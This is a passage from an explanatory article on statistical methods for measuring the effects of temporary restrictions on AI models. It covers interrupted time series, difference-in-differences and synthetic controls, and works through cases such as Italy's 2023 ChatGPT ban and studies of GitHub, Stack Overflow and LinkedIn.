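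This method requires that the restriction not affect the related series, which is hard to ensure with AI. Traffic to rival models normally rises and falls with traffic to the restricted one, but displaced users push it up during the restriction, so the forecast is too high and the loss looks larger than it was. News of the restriction can also increase searches for AI terms. A series that tracks how much people are working, such as log-ins to payroll or meeting software, predicts less well but is less likely to be affected. Researchers can test for contamination by running the same forecast on an outcome that the restriction should not have changed. Brodersen and colleagues did this for the regions without advertisements and found an increase of 2%, with an interval from −6% to 10%, which is consistent with no effect.

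### The hours around the switch

Researchers can also avoid relying on a long trend by looking only at the moments just before and after access ends. They first used regression discontinuity to compare people on either side of a cut-off, such as students who narrowly passed or failed an exam, on the assumption that they are otherwise alike. Regression discontinuity in time uses a date as the cut-off. Little else changes from one hour to the next, so a sudden jump is easier to attribute to the event. In *regression discontinuity and event*, fxdiebold (2017) gives high-frequency asset prices as a case where this works well. With a wide window around the date, the researcher has to model everything else that changed, which the post calls "very challenging, but not hopeless".

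Hausman and Rapson (2018) point out in *Regression Discontinuity in Time* that many studies described as regression discontinuities lack the narrow window. With a single daily series, a week on each side gives only 14 observations, so researchers add months of data. The result then depends on the trend they fit, as in an ordinary interrupted time series. Hausman and Rapson also warn of bias when the outcome depends on its own recent values or when short-run and long-run effects differ.

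Anthropic could apply the method to its own server logs, which presumably include the time of each request. But the Fable 5 suspension began on a Friday evening in the US, so a comparison of traffic just before and after it would also include the effect of people finishing work for the weekend. Anthropic could correct for this in its total traffic by subtracting the change over the same hours on earlier Fridays. It couldn't do the same for Fable 5 traffic, because the model had never been available on an earlier Friday. The result would also cover only the first few hours, when users had barely begun to look for a substitute.

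### What the return of access adds

A real effect of a temporary restriction should appear when the restriction begins and reverse when it ends. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list withdrawing an intervention among the ways to strengthen the design. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* repeats earlier advice to check whether an outcome responds both when a policy is reversed and when it is reinstated. A coincidental event can easily explain one of the changes, but it can explain both only if it begins and ends on about the same dates as the restriction. In the advertising study, visits returned to the forecast about a week after the campaign ended, which makes it less likely that the forecast had become inaccurate over time.

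In the regression, a researcher can add a second pair of terms for the level and slope after access returns. If the outcome goes back to its old line, the estimate also becomes more precise. Suppose the company in the example gets its model back in week 11, and its next six weeks follow the old line with the same scatter as the first six. The counterfactual for weeks 7 to 10 then lies between two observed periods instead of after only one, so the standard error of the average effect falls from about 2.2 fixes a week to 0.9. This assumes that the restriction left no lasting effect and that the company did not catch up on postponed work after week 10.

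When a restriction ends, the expected reversal is only as large as the effect on the restriction's last day, so a missing reversal is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. By week 10, the company had adapted so well that it was losing only three fixes a week, so restoring access could raise its weekly output by only about three. An analyst who expected a rebound of 12 would wrongly conclude that the restriction had never had an effect.

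Hua's developers opened slightly more pull requests a day after Fable 5 returned than during the suspension. But the number had risen just as much from the period before the launch to the suspension, and nobody had Fable 5 in either period. These averages therefore give no sign that getting the model back increased the number of pull requests.

### Growth, calendars and coincidences

A straight line is a poor forecast when the outcome is growing fast. If use of a model grows by 10% a week, from 100 units in the first week to 161 in the sixth, a straight line through those points predicts an average of about 190 for the next four weeks, while continued growth of 10% would give about 205. Judged against the straight line, a restriction that cut use by 8% would seem to have had almost no effect. Taking the logarithm of the outcome solves the problem if the percentage growth rate is constant,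 because the logarithms then follow a straight line. But growth in a new product usually slows at some point, and a line fitted to the logarithms will then predict too much use, so the restriction will appear to have caused a loss that never happened.

Researchers can check how much this matters by fitting both versions with baselines of different lengths. They can also run a placebo test, fitting the model as if the restriction had begun on an earlier date when nothing happened. If the model estimates an "effect" of −8% there too, it is fitting the trend badly. Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that the extra data points in a longer baseline make an effect easier to detect, but that old data can misrepresent the current trend if it has changed.

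Weekends and holidays can also create an apparent effect. The 18 full days without Fable 5, from Saturday 13 June to Tuesday 30 June, included six weekend days, a third of the total, compared with two-sevenths in an ordinary week. If developers finish 100 tasks on a weekday and 40 on a weekend day, they average 80 a day over those 18 days and almost 83 over full weeks, a fall of 3.4% due to the calendar alone. Friday 19 June was also a US public holiday. If developers finished only as many tasks that day as on a weekend day, the fall grows to 7.5%.

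Researchers can correct for most calendar-driven changes in usage by including weekdays and holidays in their statistical model. School terms and summer holidays are harder to correct for because they occur only once a year. Many schools close in June, and students then have less reason to use a chatbot. To separate this from the effect of a restriction, a researcher needs usage data from earlier Junes, which doesn't exist for a new AI model. The best available substitute is often a related series with a longer history, such as total visits to educational websites.

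The most familiar threat to this comparison is other launches and faults in the same weeks. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* says that a time series from a single group is rarely unambiguous for this reason, and adds that reforms often come in bundles after a shocking incident. Daily data sometimes help. If an outcome changed on 16 June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and not on the 13th, the suspension is a less likely cause. Researchers can also check a second outcome that the competing event would affect but the restriction would not.

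A restriction can also be a response to the outcome being measured. A developer that normally sees about 20 cases of misuse a week might withdraw a model after a week with 35. The following week would probably have had fewer than 35 anyway, because part of the spike was chance. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole fall would look like an effect of the withdrawal. Leaving the days that triggered the decision out of the baseline reduces this error. The problem is much smaller for a study of coding output during the Fable 5 suspension, since the amount of code people were writing was not the reason the government acted.

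Finally, an average may change because the group being measured changed, or because the way its activity is recorded did. Suppose that 50 developers each open ten pull requests a week and 50 others each open two, so the average is six. If half of the second group stop working when a model becomes unavailable, the average among those still active rises to 7.3, although the total has fallen. Wilder and Zhou say that studies of AI deployments without a comparison group should at least report the earlier trend and any change in who is in the population. Similarly, if an update to Claude Code had altered the line that names the model, Hua's data would have shown a change in use that had not happened.

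### Days that resemble each other

Even when the forecast is right on average, its uncertainty is easy to understate because errors on consecutive days are often related. If developers are unusually busy on Tuesday, they will probably be busy on Wednesday too. Statisticians call this autocorrelation and often write it as e_t = ρ·e_(t−1) + w_t, where e_t is the forecast error on day t, ρ is the correlation between one day's error and the next, and w_t is new random variation. When ρ is positive, each day adds less information than an independent observation would.

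The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. For an average over N days, it is roughly N × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.6, 18 daily values give about the same precision as 18 × 0.4/1.6 = 4.5 independent ones. The standard error of the average is then √(18/4.5) = 2 times what the usual formula gives, so the confidence interval should be at least twice as wide. The *equiv_sample_size* manual page for NCL, a tool for analysing climate data, recommends this approximation only for series of 50 values or more. A more exact calculation for 18 days gives about 5.0, which makes little practical difference.

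*Accounting for Autocorrelation* gives a more extreme example, using 160 seasonal averages of the temperature of the lower atmosphere. The correlation between consecutive averages is 0.91, so the 160 averages carry about as much information as seven independent values. Adjusting for this correlation leaves the estimated warming at 0.212°C per decade but increases its margin of error from 0.021 to 0.146.

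Correcting for autocorrelation requires an estimate of ρ, and estimates from short series are poor. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series studies*, simulated 800 combinations of effect, autocorrelation and series length, with 10,000 datasets for each. All the methods they tried estimated the effect correctly on average, but underestimated autocorrelation in short series and generally gave confidence intervals that were too narrow. The Durbin–Watson test, the standard check for autocorrelation, was of little use. It detected autocorrelation in only 7% of datasets with 48 points and a true ρ of 0.2, and never detected it in series with fewer than 12 points.

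The choice of statistical method can decide whether a result looks convincing. Turner and colleagues used several methods to reanalyse 34 monthly values from a study of hospital infections before and after a change in cleaning. The estimates of the immediate effect were similar, from −0.37 to −0.44 infections per 1,000 patient-days. But the p-values, which give the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect, ranged from 0.002 to 0.095, on both sides of the usual threshold of 0.05.

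For series of fewer than 12 points, Turner and colleagues prefer ordinary regression with no correction, because a bad estimate of ρ does more harm than no estimate. For longer series, they recommend restricted maximum likelihood. Researchers studying an 18-day restriction can also estimate ρ from several months of daily data before the restriction, if those data exist, and show how the interval changes if ρ is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

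### Weekly and monthly totals

Many public statistics are not available daily. Suppose an outcome fell by 10% on each of the 18 days in June without Fable 5, and each day normally contributes equally to the total. The June total would fall by 10% × 18/30, or 6%, and the total for the 91-day quarter would fall by only about 2%.

A researcher who knows the dates can correct for this dilution by setting D_t for June to 0.6, the share of the month without access, instead of 1. The regression then estimates the 10% fall on the affected days. But the correction also divides the error by 0.6, so if the June total normally differs from its forecast by 3%, the corrected estimate has an error of 5%. With only one restricted month, the regression also cannot estimate a slope to determine whether the effect grew or faded.

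Weekly data are better, but the suspension covers only two complete Monday-to-Sunday weeks, those of 15 and 22 June, because it began on a Friday evening and ended on a Wednesday. The weeks immediately before and after each include two full days without the model, so a 10% daily fall would lower their weekly totals by only 2.9%. Counting these partial weeks as normal makes the baseline too low, while counting them as restricted makes the estimated effect too small. The researcher can leave them out or give each a D_t of 2/7.

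Totals over long periods also hide postponed work. If a team puts off work in the middle of June and finishes it before the end of the month, the monthly total will not change, however much the team depended on the model.

### When to believe the comparison

A before-and-after comparison is believable when the effect is large compared with the changes that occur over similar periods without a restriction. A baseline long enough to contain many such periods is the most direct way to check this. Six months of daily data contain ten separate 18-day stretches, and each can serve as a placebo test. If the outcome differed from its forecast by 1 to 3% in those stretches, chance and ordinary trends are poor explanations for a 15% difference during the restriction, but they could plausibly explain a 4% difference.

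A before, during and after comparison requires an outcome that responds within days and records detailed enough to show when it changed. The reason for the restriction must be unrelated to any recent spike or slump in the outcome. The researcher should choose the baseline, the shape of the effect and the expected size of the reversal before looking at the restricted period. Any remaining explanation should have to account for why the outcome changed both on the day access ended and on the day it returned.

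Requests to a restricted model's own servers can meet these conditions, and so can traffic to its closest substitutes if no rival launches that week. The number of pull requests that developers open is a borderline case. It has a long daily history, but it also has strong weekday patterns and showed hardly any response in Hua's data. National output and employment meet almost none of the conditions for an episode as short as the Fable 5 suspension. Outcomes such as time saved with Fable 5 itself had no usable baseline, because the model had been public for only three days.

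## Comparing with people or places that kept access

A group that kept its access goes through the same weekends, holidays and rival launches as the group that lost it. Difference-in-differences uses the change in such a comparison group to estimate how the affected group would have changed without the restriction.

### The two-by-two calculation

Suppose output in one country falls from 100 to 92 when a restriction begins, while output in a country that kept access falls from 100 to 97.

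| | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected country | 100 | 92 | −8 |
| Comparison country | 100 | 97 | −3 |
| Difference | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The comparison country lost 3 units without any restriction, perhaps because of a holiday. If the affected country would also have lost 3, its counterfactual is 97 and the restriction's effect is −5.

The two groups do not have to start at the same level. In the earlier example of four software teams, A and B shipped more fixes than C and D, so comparing their output made it look as if losing the model had raised output by 13. Suppose in the week before, when all four teams had access, A and B averaged 40 fixes and C and D averaged 22. A and B then fell to 35 while C and D stayed at 22, so difference-in-differences gives −5, the true effect.

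*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions behind the calculation. The most important is parallel trends, which means that without the restriction, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Selection bias does not distort the estimate if it is the same size in both periods. The restriction must also have no effect before it begins (no anticipation) and no effect on the comparison group (no spillovers).

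Trends that are parallel in absolute numbers may not be parallel in percentages. If a chatbot grows from 200,000 to 210,000 users in the affected country and from 100,000 to 110,000 in the comparison country, both gained 10,000 users and the estimated effect is zero. In percentages, the affected country grew by 5% and the comparison country by 10%, so the restriction seems to have halved growth. Use of a new AI model often grows fast and from very different starting points, so the choice between absolute numbers and percentages can decide the result. Researchers should choose before they see the data from the restricted period.

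### Earlier drift and event-study plots

Now suppose the affected country had already been losing 2 units per period relative to the comparison country. If that drift had continued, the country would have lost 2 of the 5 units even without the restriction, so the effect of the restriction is −5 − (−2) = −3. This correction still assumes that the drift would have continued at the same rate.

Researchers look for such a drift with an event-study plot, which shows the gap between the two groups in each period minus the gap in the last period before the restriction. If trends were parallel, the earlier points lie near zero, and the later points show the effect over time. In the example with drift, the points are +6, +4, +2 and 0 before the restriction and −5 in the first restricted period, where a straight line would have reached only −2. According to Roth (2024), readers generally find a plot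 more convincing if it jumps or bends near the date of the event, because a steady drift cannot produce that pattern.

Many researchers also test whether the earlier points differ significantly from zero, and treat an insignificant result as support for parallel trends. But noisy data can hide a drift that matters. If there is only one earlier point and its standard error is 2, a drift of 2 units per period will produce a significant result only about 17% of the time. The rest of the time, the researcher would report an effect of −5 instead of −3.

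Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, examined how serious this is in practice. Roth searched three leading economics journals and found 70 papers with event-study plots, 12 of which had suitable data. For each, Roth simulated a straight-line drift large enough for the usual test to detect it 80% of the time. The resulting bias was often about as large as the paper's reported effect, and sometimes larger. With a smaller drift that the test would detect half the time, the 95% confidence interval in the worst case contained the true effect only 24% of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a drift its data could rule out.

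Publishing only the results that pass the test can make the bias worse. Every point in the plot is measured relative to the same reference period. If chance raises the affected group's outcome in that period, an earlier decline looks flatter, so the study is more likely to pass. The fall afterwards also looks steeper. In one of the simulated cases, this selection roughly doubled the bias in the estimate for the first period.

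### How much drift would overturn a result

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the yes-or-no test with a range. The researcher states how far the groups could have drifted apart during the restriction, judging by how far they drifted before it, and reports every effect consistent with that. One version limits the later drift to a multiple, written M̄, of the largest earlier shift between two periods. Another limits how much the slope of the drift can change from one period to the next. For the first restricted period in the example, the options are:

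| Assumption | Drift in that period | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends | 0 | −5 |
| The earlier drift continues in a straight line | −2 | −3 |
| The slope changes by at most 1 | −3 to −1 | −4 to −2 |
| The drift is at most as large as the largest earlier shift (M̄ = 1) | −2 to +2 | −7 to −3 |
| The drift is at most 2.5 times as large (M̄ = 2.5) | −5 to +5 | −10 to 0 |

*Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) points out that the straight-line correction is the special case in which the slope is not allowed to change. The ranges in the table don't account for chance. The full method of Rambachan and Roth widens them to allow for errors in measuring both the earlier drift and the effect. The ranges also widen as the restriction goes on, because small shifts can add up.

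The breakdown value is the value of M̄ at which the range first includes zero. It is 2.5 in this example, so only a drift at least 2.5 times the largest earlier one could explain the whole fall. Breakdown values in real studies can be much lower. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) estimates how Google's AI search affected the discussion site Reddit. Allowing for chance, the breakdown value is 0.3 for the number of comments per day and 0.5 for the number of people commenting. A drift a little over 0.3 times the largest earlier one would be enough to make the effect on comments statistically insignificant. The largest earlier drift may come from a single odd week, so *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method to averages of the earlier drifts.

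### Building a comparison from several places

When no single country resembles the affected one closely enough, researchers can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several countries chosen to track the affected country before the restriction. Researchers have applied both this method and difference-in-differences to Italy's ChatGPT ban, with conflicting results.

The researcher first lists countries that kept access and suffered no large shock of their own. A computer then searches for the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that bring the weighted average of these countries closest to the affected country before the restriction. The researcher checks the fit, keeps the weights fixed, and measures the gap between the affected country and the weighted average during the restriction.

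| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Restricted week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected country | 50 | 54 | 57 | 52 |
| Country B | 40 | 46 | 48 | 50 |
| Country C | 60 | 62 | 66 | 70 |
| Country D | 80 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| Half B and half C | 50 | 54 | 57 | 60 |

Half of B plus half of C matches the affected country exactly in all three earlier weeks, and D gets a weight of zero. The estimated effect is 52 − 60 = −8. The researcher can then run a placebo test by repeating the procedure for B, C and D in turn, as if each had been restricted. If one of them also shows a gap of 8, the result for the affected country is unremarkable.

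A close fit is weak evidence when the period before the restriction is short. If the data contained only one week before the restriction, many combinations of countries would match that week's number, however differently those countries were developing. In the table, three-quarters of B plus a quarter of D also gives exactly 50 in week 1. It predicts 56 for the restricted week, so the estimated effect would be −4 instead of −8. We can tell that this combination is wrong only from weeks 2 and 3, where it gives 52 and 54. With 20 candidate countries, even three weeks may not be enough, because the computer can find weights that reproduce the affected country's random ups and downs. Those will not continue into the restricted period, so the close fit makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

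A longer earlier period also gives any real difference in trends more time to appear. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog gives this as the main reason for always choosing the dataset with more periods before the event. When the fit is imperfect, researchers can again work with bounds. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) allows the affected unit to drift away from its synthetic control at up to a stated rate, and widens the confidence interval to cover the worst case.

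Synthetic difference-in-differences combines the two methods. It weights the comparison countries so that their average moves in parallel with the affected country, but doesn't have to match its level. This helps when the affected country's level is higher or lower than that of every comparison country, because no weighted average could match it. The method also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict the comparison countries' later outcomes.

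### An AI tool that reached Australia late

Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to an AI writing tool on 2 October 2023. Australians had to wait until late December, apparently for internal logistical reasons unrelated to how Australian petitions were doing. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compares the four countries during the eleven weeks in between, using as a baseline the 65 weeks before April 2023, when the company began testing the tool on some users.

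The tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, on a base of 110 words, and made petitions more similar to one another. There is no sign that it made them more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6.4 to +1.3. The main analysis, which grouped errors by month, found a significant fall of 5.3 points in the share that reached ten signatures. When Corpus and colleagues grouped errors by country instead, the interval for that change ran from −11.6 to +0.95, while the increase in length remained significant. Roth and colleagues recommend grouping errors at the level at which access was assigned, which here is the country, although the usual formulas are unreliable with only four countries. The evidence that the tool made petitions less successful is therefore weak.

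These are effects of having access to the built-in tool, whether or not people used it. In the last week of the comparison, a classifier labelled 68% of petitions in the three countries and 28% of those in Australia as AI-written. Some of the Australian petitions were mislabelled, since the classifier had also labelled about 9% of petitions as AI-written in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Others were probably written with general chatbots. So the study compares access to a convenient built-in tool with whatever Australians were already using, and the effect of AI compared with no AI could be larger.

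Australia was the only comparison country in the main analysis. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends were too different from those of the three countries. Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a failure gives a clear reason to reject a comparison. A synthetic control that mixed Australia, New Zealand and India produced similar estimates, and a placebo test with a launch date one year earlier found no significant effects. Neither check rules out a shock specific to Australia in those eleven weeks, such as the national referendum on 14 October 2023, which may have changed what people petitioned about and how readily others signed.

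Corpus and colleagues could not use difference-in-differences for the number of people writing petitions, because that number had followed different trends in different countries. They instead used a Bayesian forecast from related series and found no clear change.

### LinkedIn's data policy in Hong Kong

A study of the job site LinkedIn covers a temporary restriction. In August 2024, LinkedIn began using its members' data to train generative AI models. It stopped doing so for members in Hong Kong on 11 October 2024, after the privacy regulator there raised concerns, and resumed on 3 November 2025. The restriction applied to training data and nobody lost access to a model, so any effect on users had to come through worse matching of people to jobs.

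*The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares firms in Hong Kong, where LinkedIn paused its use of the data, with firms in Singapore, where it continued. Monthly turnover, the number of people joining and leaving a firm divided by its staff, rose in Hong Kong by 0.20 percentage points relative to Singapore, about 15% of its average of 1.36%. Job advertisements stayed up 3.4 days longer, compared with an average of 31 days, and the share that led to a hire fell by 1.4 percentage points from about 25%. That share rose again after LinkedIn resumed using the data, which makes it less likely that another event in October 2024 caused the changes.

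The size of the effect on turnover is much less certain than these figures suggest. When Chen and colleagues added firms in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan to the comparison group, the estimate fell from 0.20 to 0.02 points. They describe the results as quantitatively similar, which is true for how long employees stay but not for turnover. Their placebo test, which moved the date of the restriction to October 2023, gave −0.11 points. This was not statistically significant, but it is more than half the size of the main estimate, so ordinary differences between the two economies may be large enough to affect the results. The main analysis has 280,277 monthly observations of firms, but they come from only two places, and a shock to Singapore's job market would affect thousands of them at once.

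The baseline also makes the result harder to interpret. It covers the twelve months before the restriction, but LinkedIn was using members' data in only about the last two. LinkedIn therefore wasn't using Hong Kong members' data for most of both periods, while in Singapore it went from rarely using members' data to always using it. Much of the estimated loss in Hong Kong could be a gain in Singapore. Either would be an effect of using the data, but a regulator who concluded that outcomes in Hong Kong got worse might be mistaken.

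### Early evidence from Stack Overflow

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) provides some of the earliest evidence on access to ChatGPT. It compares weekly posts on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, with those on four other forums from January 2022 to May 2023. Two were the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese equivalent, whose users had difficulty accessing ChatGPT because OpenAI did not offer it in Russia or China. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was still bad at.

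Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Relative to the other forums, they fell by 15% on average over those months and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. The decline grew as more people adopted ChatGPT, so the six-month average understates the later effect.

Some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT through VPNs, and presumably some mathematicians used it too. This would have reduced posting on the comparison forums, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound. That follows only if nothing else changed the difference in posting between the forums. But the Russian and Chinese forums were also exposed to other events, including the invasion of Ukraine, whose effect is visible in the earlier data.

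The comparison was usable only for a short time. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had data up to spring 2024 but chose not to extend the estimate, because good models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics. A study today would need different comparison groups, and might have trouble finding any that make little use of AI.

### When everyone loses access

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every country at once, so there is no country where we can observe what would have happened with the model still available. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) states the general rule that a design that needs an unaffected comparison group cannot estimate the effect once every unit is affected.

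Mythos 5 is a partial exception. From 26 June, some US organisations had access again while partners abroad did not, which allows an ordinary comparison for a few days. When access returns in stages, the groups that have regained it should be compared with those still waiting. Roth and colleagues warn that a standard regression may also use groups whose access has already changed as comparisons, and can then give an estimate with the opposite sign to every true effect.

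For Fable 5, researchers have to compare people who relied on the model heavily with people who hardly used it. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, describe a well-known precedent. When the US federal minimum wage rose in the early 1990s, no state was exempt. The economist David Card therefore compared states by the share of teenagers who had earned less than the new minimum. For an AI suspension, the equivalent regression is:

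ΔY_i = a + b·E_i + u_i

- ΔY_i is the change in the outcome for firm i between the period before the suspension and the suspension itself.
- E_i is the firm's exposure, such as the share of its work that it did with the model beforehand.
- b is the additional change for a firm that did all its work with the model, compared with a firm that did none.
- a is the change that all firms share, and u_i is the error.

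Suppose firms with 50% exposure lose 12 units of output and firms with 10% exposure lose 4. The more exposed firms lose 8 more units and their exposure is 0.4 higher, so b = −8 / 0.4 = −20. Exposure then accounts for 10 of the 12 units lost by the more exposed firms and 2 of the 4 lost by the less exposed firms. The remaining 2 units lost in each group are the common change, so a = −2.

Comparisons can also use units other than firms. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also compared 69 programming languages on Stack Overflow. Posts fell more for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had more training data, than for niche ones. A causal explanation is more believable when greater exposure consistently goes with a larger change, as in the early research on smoking and lung cancer.

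The method assumes that heavy and light users were on parallel trends, which is doubtful for a new model. Early adopters may work in faster-growing firms or start more ambitious projects. It also assumes what Callaway and colleagues call strong parallel trends, meaning that at any level of exposure, light users would have responded to the loss in the same way as heavy users. Suppose heavy users lose 20 units of output per unit of exposure, but light users lose 40, because they save the model for tasks where nothing else works. If exposure is 0.5 for heavy users and 0.1 for light users, output falls by 10 in the first group and 4 in the second. The regression gives b = −6/0.4 = −15, a smaller loss per unit of exposure than either group suffered. Tests of earlier trends cannot detect this problem, because nobody had yet lost the model.

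Exposure is also hard to measure. *Does regional variation in wage levels identify the effects of a national minimum wage?* (2023) warns that such regressions make strong assumptions about who is affected and by how much, and that the estimates may be wrong if the true relationship is not a straight line or the right measure of exposure can't be observed. A firm's use of Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension reflects curiosity more than dependence. Earlier use of Anthropic's other models is a steadier measure, but it doesn't show which firms would have moved their important work to Fable 5. Random errors in measuring exposure usually pull b towards zero, so a study could find little difference between the groups even if the suspension was harmful.

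Even a perfect measure would not reveal an effect that is the same for everyone. The common loss of 2 units in the example could be due to a public holiday, or to the suspension if displaced users slowed down every rival service or if firms of all kinds postponed AI projects for fear of another government order. The regression combines these effects in a and cannot separate them. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026) explains that adding more firms does not solve it, because the evidence on a common effect comes from changes over time, so its precision depends on the number of periods. If a researcher assumes that firms with no exposure lost nothing, the national loss is b times average exposure, but that assumption leaves out the losses that spread beyond the model's own users. The alternative is to forecast the total from its own past, but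 the resulting estimate is uncertain because the episode lasted only 18 days.

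## Italy's ChatGPT ban and the conflicting estimates of its effect

ChatGPT stayed available in similar countries during Italy's ban, so researchers could compare Italians with people who kept access. On 30 March 2023, the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had discovered a fault that let some users see other people's chat histories. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March and restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and letting people object to the use of their data for training. According to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the regulator gave no warning and acted on privacy grounds. People therefore had no time to prepare, and the decision was not a response to economic conditions.

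These are good conditions for a study, but published estimates differ on whether Italian software developers produced less, the same amount, or more without ChatGPT.

### Three studies of GitHub

Three of the studies apply difference-in-differences to the public GitHub activity of users who give their location in their profile. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, had results before the ban ended. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Their preferred outcome was whether a user published a release (a packaged program that others can download) that day. Among users who named an employer or other organisation, this probability fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first two working days of the ban, with a standard error of 0.5. The average probability was 2.4%, so they reported that output had fallen by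 around 50%. Total activity and two broader measures of output did not change significantly. The estimate for releases was close to zero for the next three working days in their data.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this analysis with one of 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and used four working days before and after the ban began. It changed the main outcome to whether a user did anything productive that day, such as committing code (saving a change to a project) or closing a pull request. The probability rose by 0.62 percentage points from an average of 23.14%, but the increase was not statistically significant (standard error 0.76). Among users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, it rose by about 2 points, or 8–9% of the average. The probability of closing an issue (a bug report or feature request)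 fell by 0.45 points from an average of 1.42%.

In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks and matched the Italians with similar users abroad. During the ban, the combined number of commits, pull requests and new projects fell by 6.4%. The number of programming languages that developers used for the first time fell by 8.4%, though this drop is significant only at the 10% level. After access returned, "knowledge sharing" (code reviews, issue reports and discussions) was 9.6% above its level before the ban.

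| Study | Comparison countries | Period | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | 2 working days before, 2 during | Any release that day | −50% among users with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before, 4 during | Any productive action that day | +2.7%, not significant |
| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Weekly number of commits, pull requests and new projects | −6.4% |

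### Releases, active days and commits

The estimated 50% fall in releases is based on very few events. About 960 of the Italian users named an organisation, and about 2.4% of them would normally publish a release on a given day. Over two working days, that makes about 46 user-days with a release, of which the estimate implies about 23 were missing. A release also comes at the end of weeks of work, so it is a poor measure of how much code someone wrote on a particular day. The main table in Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper has 16 estimates of the ban's effect, and the fall in releases is the only one significant at the 5% level. If the ban had no effect and the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 56%. The 2024 paper doesn't report releases separately.

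The two larger studies use different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky record whether a developer is active, while Bonabi and colleagues use a count of activity, 90% of which is commits. A minority of very active developers make a large share of those commits, so the first measure can show a gain when the second shows a loss. Suppose five developers make 0, 0, 1, 2 and 27 commits on a day with ChatGPT, and 0, 1, 1, 2 and 20 on a day without it. The share of developers who are active rises from 60% to 80%, while the total falls from 30 commits to 24.

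This probably explains only part of the disagreement. When Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their 2024 analysis with the logarithm of counts, they still found no overall fall and a significant rise among less experienced users. But logarithms reduce the influence of the most active developers, so this check does not fully reproduce the other study's measure.

### Days, weeks and Easter

The length of the period studied cannot explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to show the effects of losing ChatGPT, because software development takes place in longer cycles. But their own estimate for the first week alone, 1 to 7 April, is a fall of 8.7%, larger than their estimate for the whole ban. That week includes all four days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no fall.

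The length of the baseline may matter more. In Bonabi and colleagues' data, Italian productivity relative to France and Portugal was about 6% higher seven and eight weeks before the ban than in the last week before it. None of the weekly estimates from before the ban differs significantly from zero, so the data pass the usual test for parallel trends, but the high early weeks still raise the baseline. Averaging the published weekly estimates gives a fall of about 6.4% relative to all eight weeks before the ban, and about 4% relative to the last four.

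Kreitmeir and Raschky have the opposite problem, because anything unusual in their four baseline days affects the whole estimate. They ran a placebo test that compared 27–30 March with the week before, as if the ban had started a week early. They describe the results as insignificant, and most are, but their measure of merged pull requests fell by 0.70 points (standard error 0.29). The same four days are the baseline for the real analysis, so an unusually low value there would produce a false fall in the placebo test and a false rise during the ban. Among less experienced users, the placebo estimate is −0.61 points and the estimate for the ban is +1.18, so about half of the apparent gain could be a return to normal.

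The ban also began in the week before Easter. Kreitmeir and Raschky left out Good Friday, but Thursday 6 April was a public holiday in most of Spain and not in Italy, which would make Italians look more active by comparison. Dropping Spain, or either of the other countries, did not change their results much. As a second placebo test, they ran the analysis on the same two weeks before Easter 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The probability that less experienced Italians produced something rose by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points in the year of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky find the 2022 estimate reassuring because it isn't significant, with a standard error of 1.7, but it does not rule out that Easter caused most of the rise in 2023.

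Bonabi and colleagues control for the number of working days in each country and week, but not for the days that people choose to take off. Productivity was 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4% lower in the four weeks of the ban than in the last week before it. The fourth week included Tuesday 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. Many Italians could get a four-day weekend by taking the Monday off.

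### An extrapolated trend

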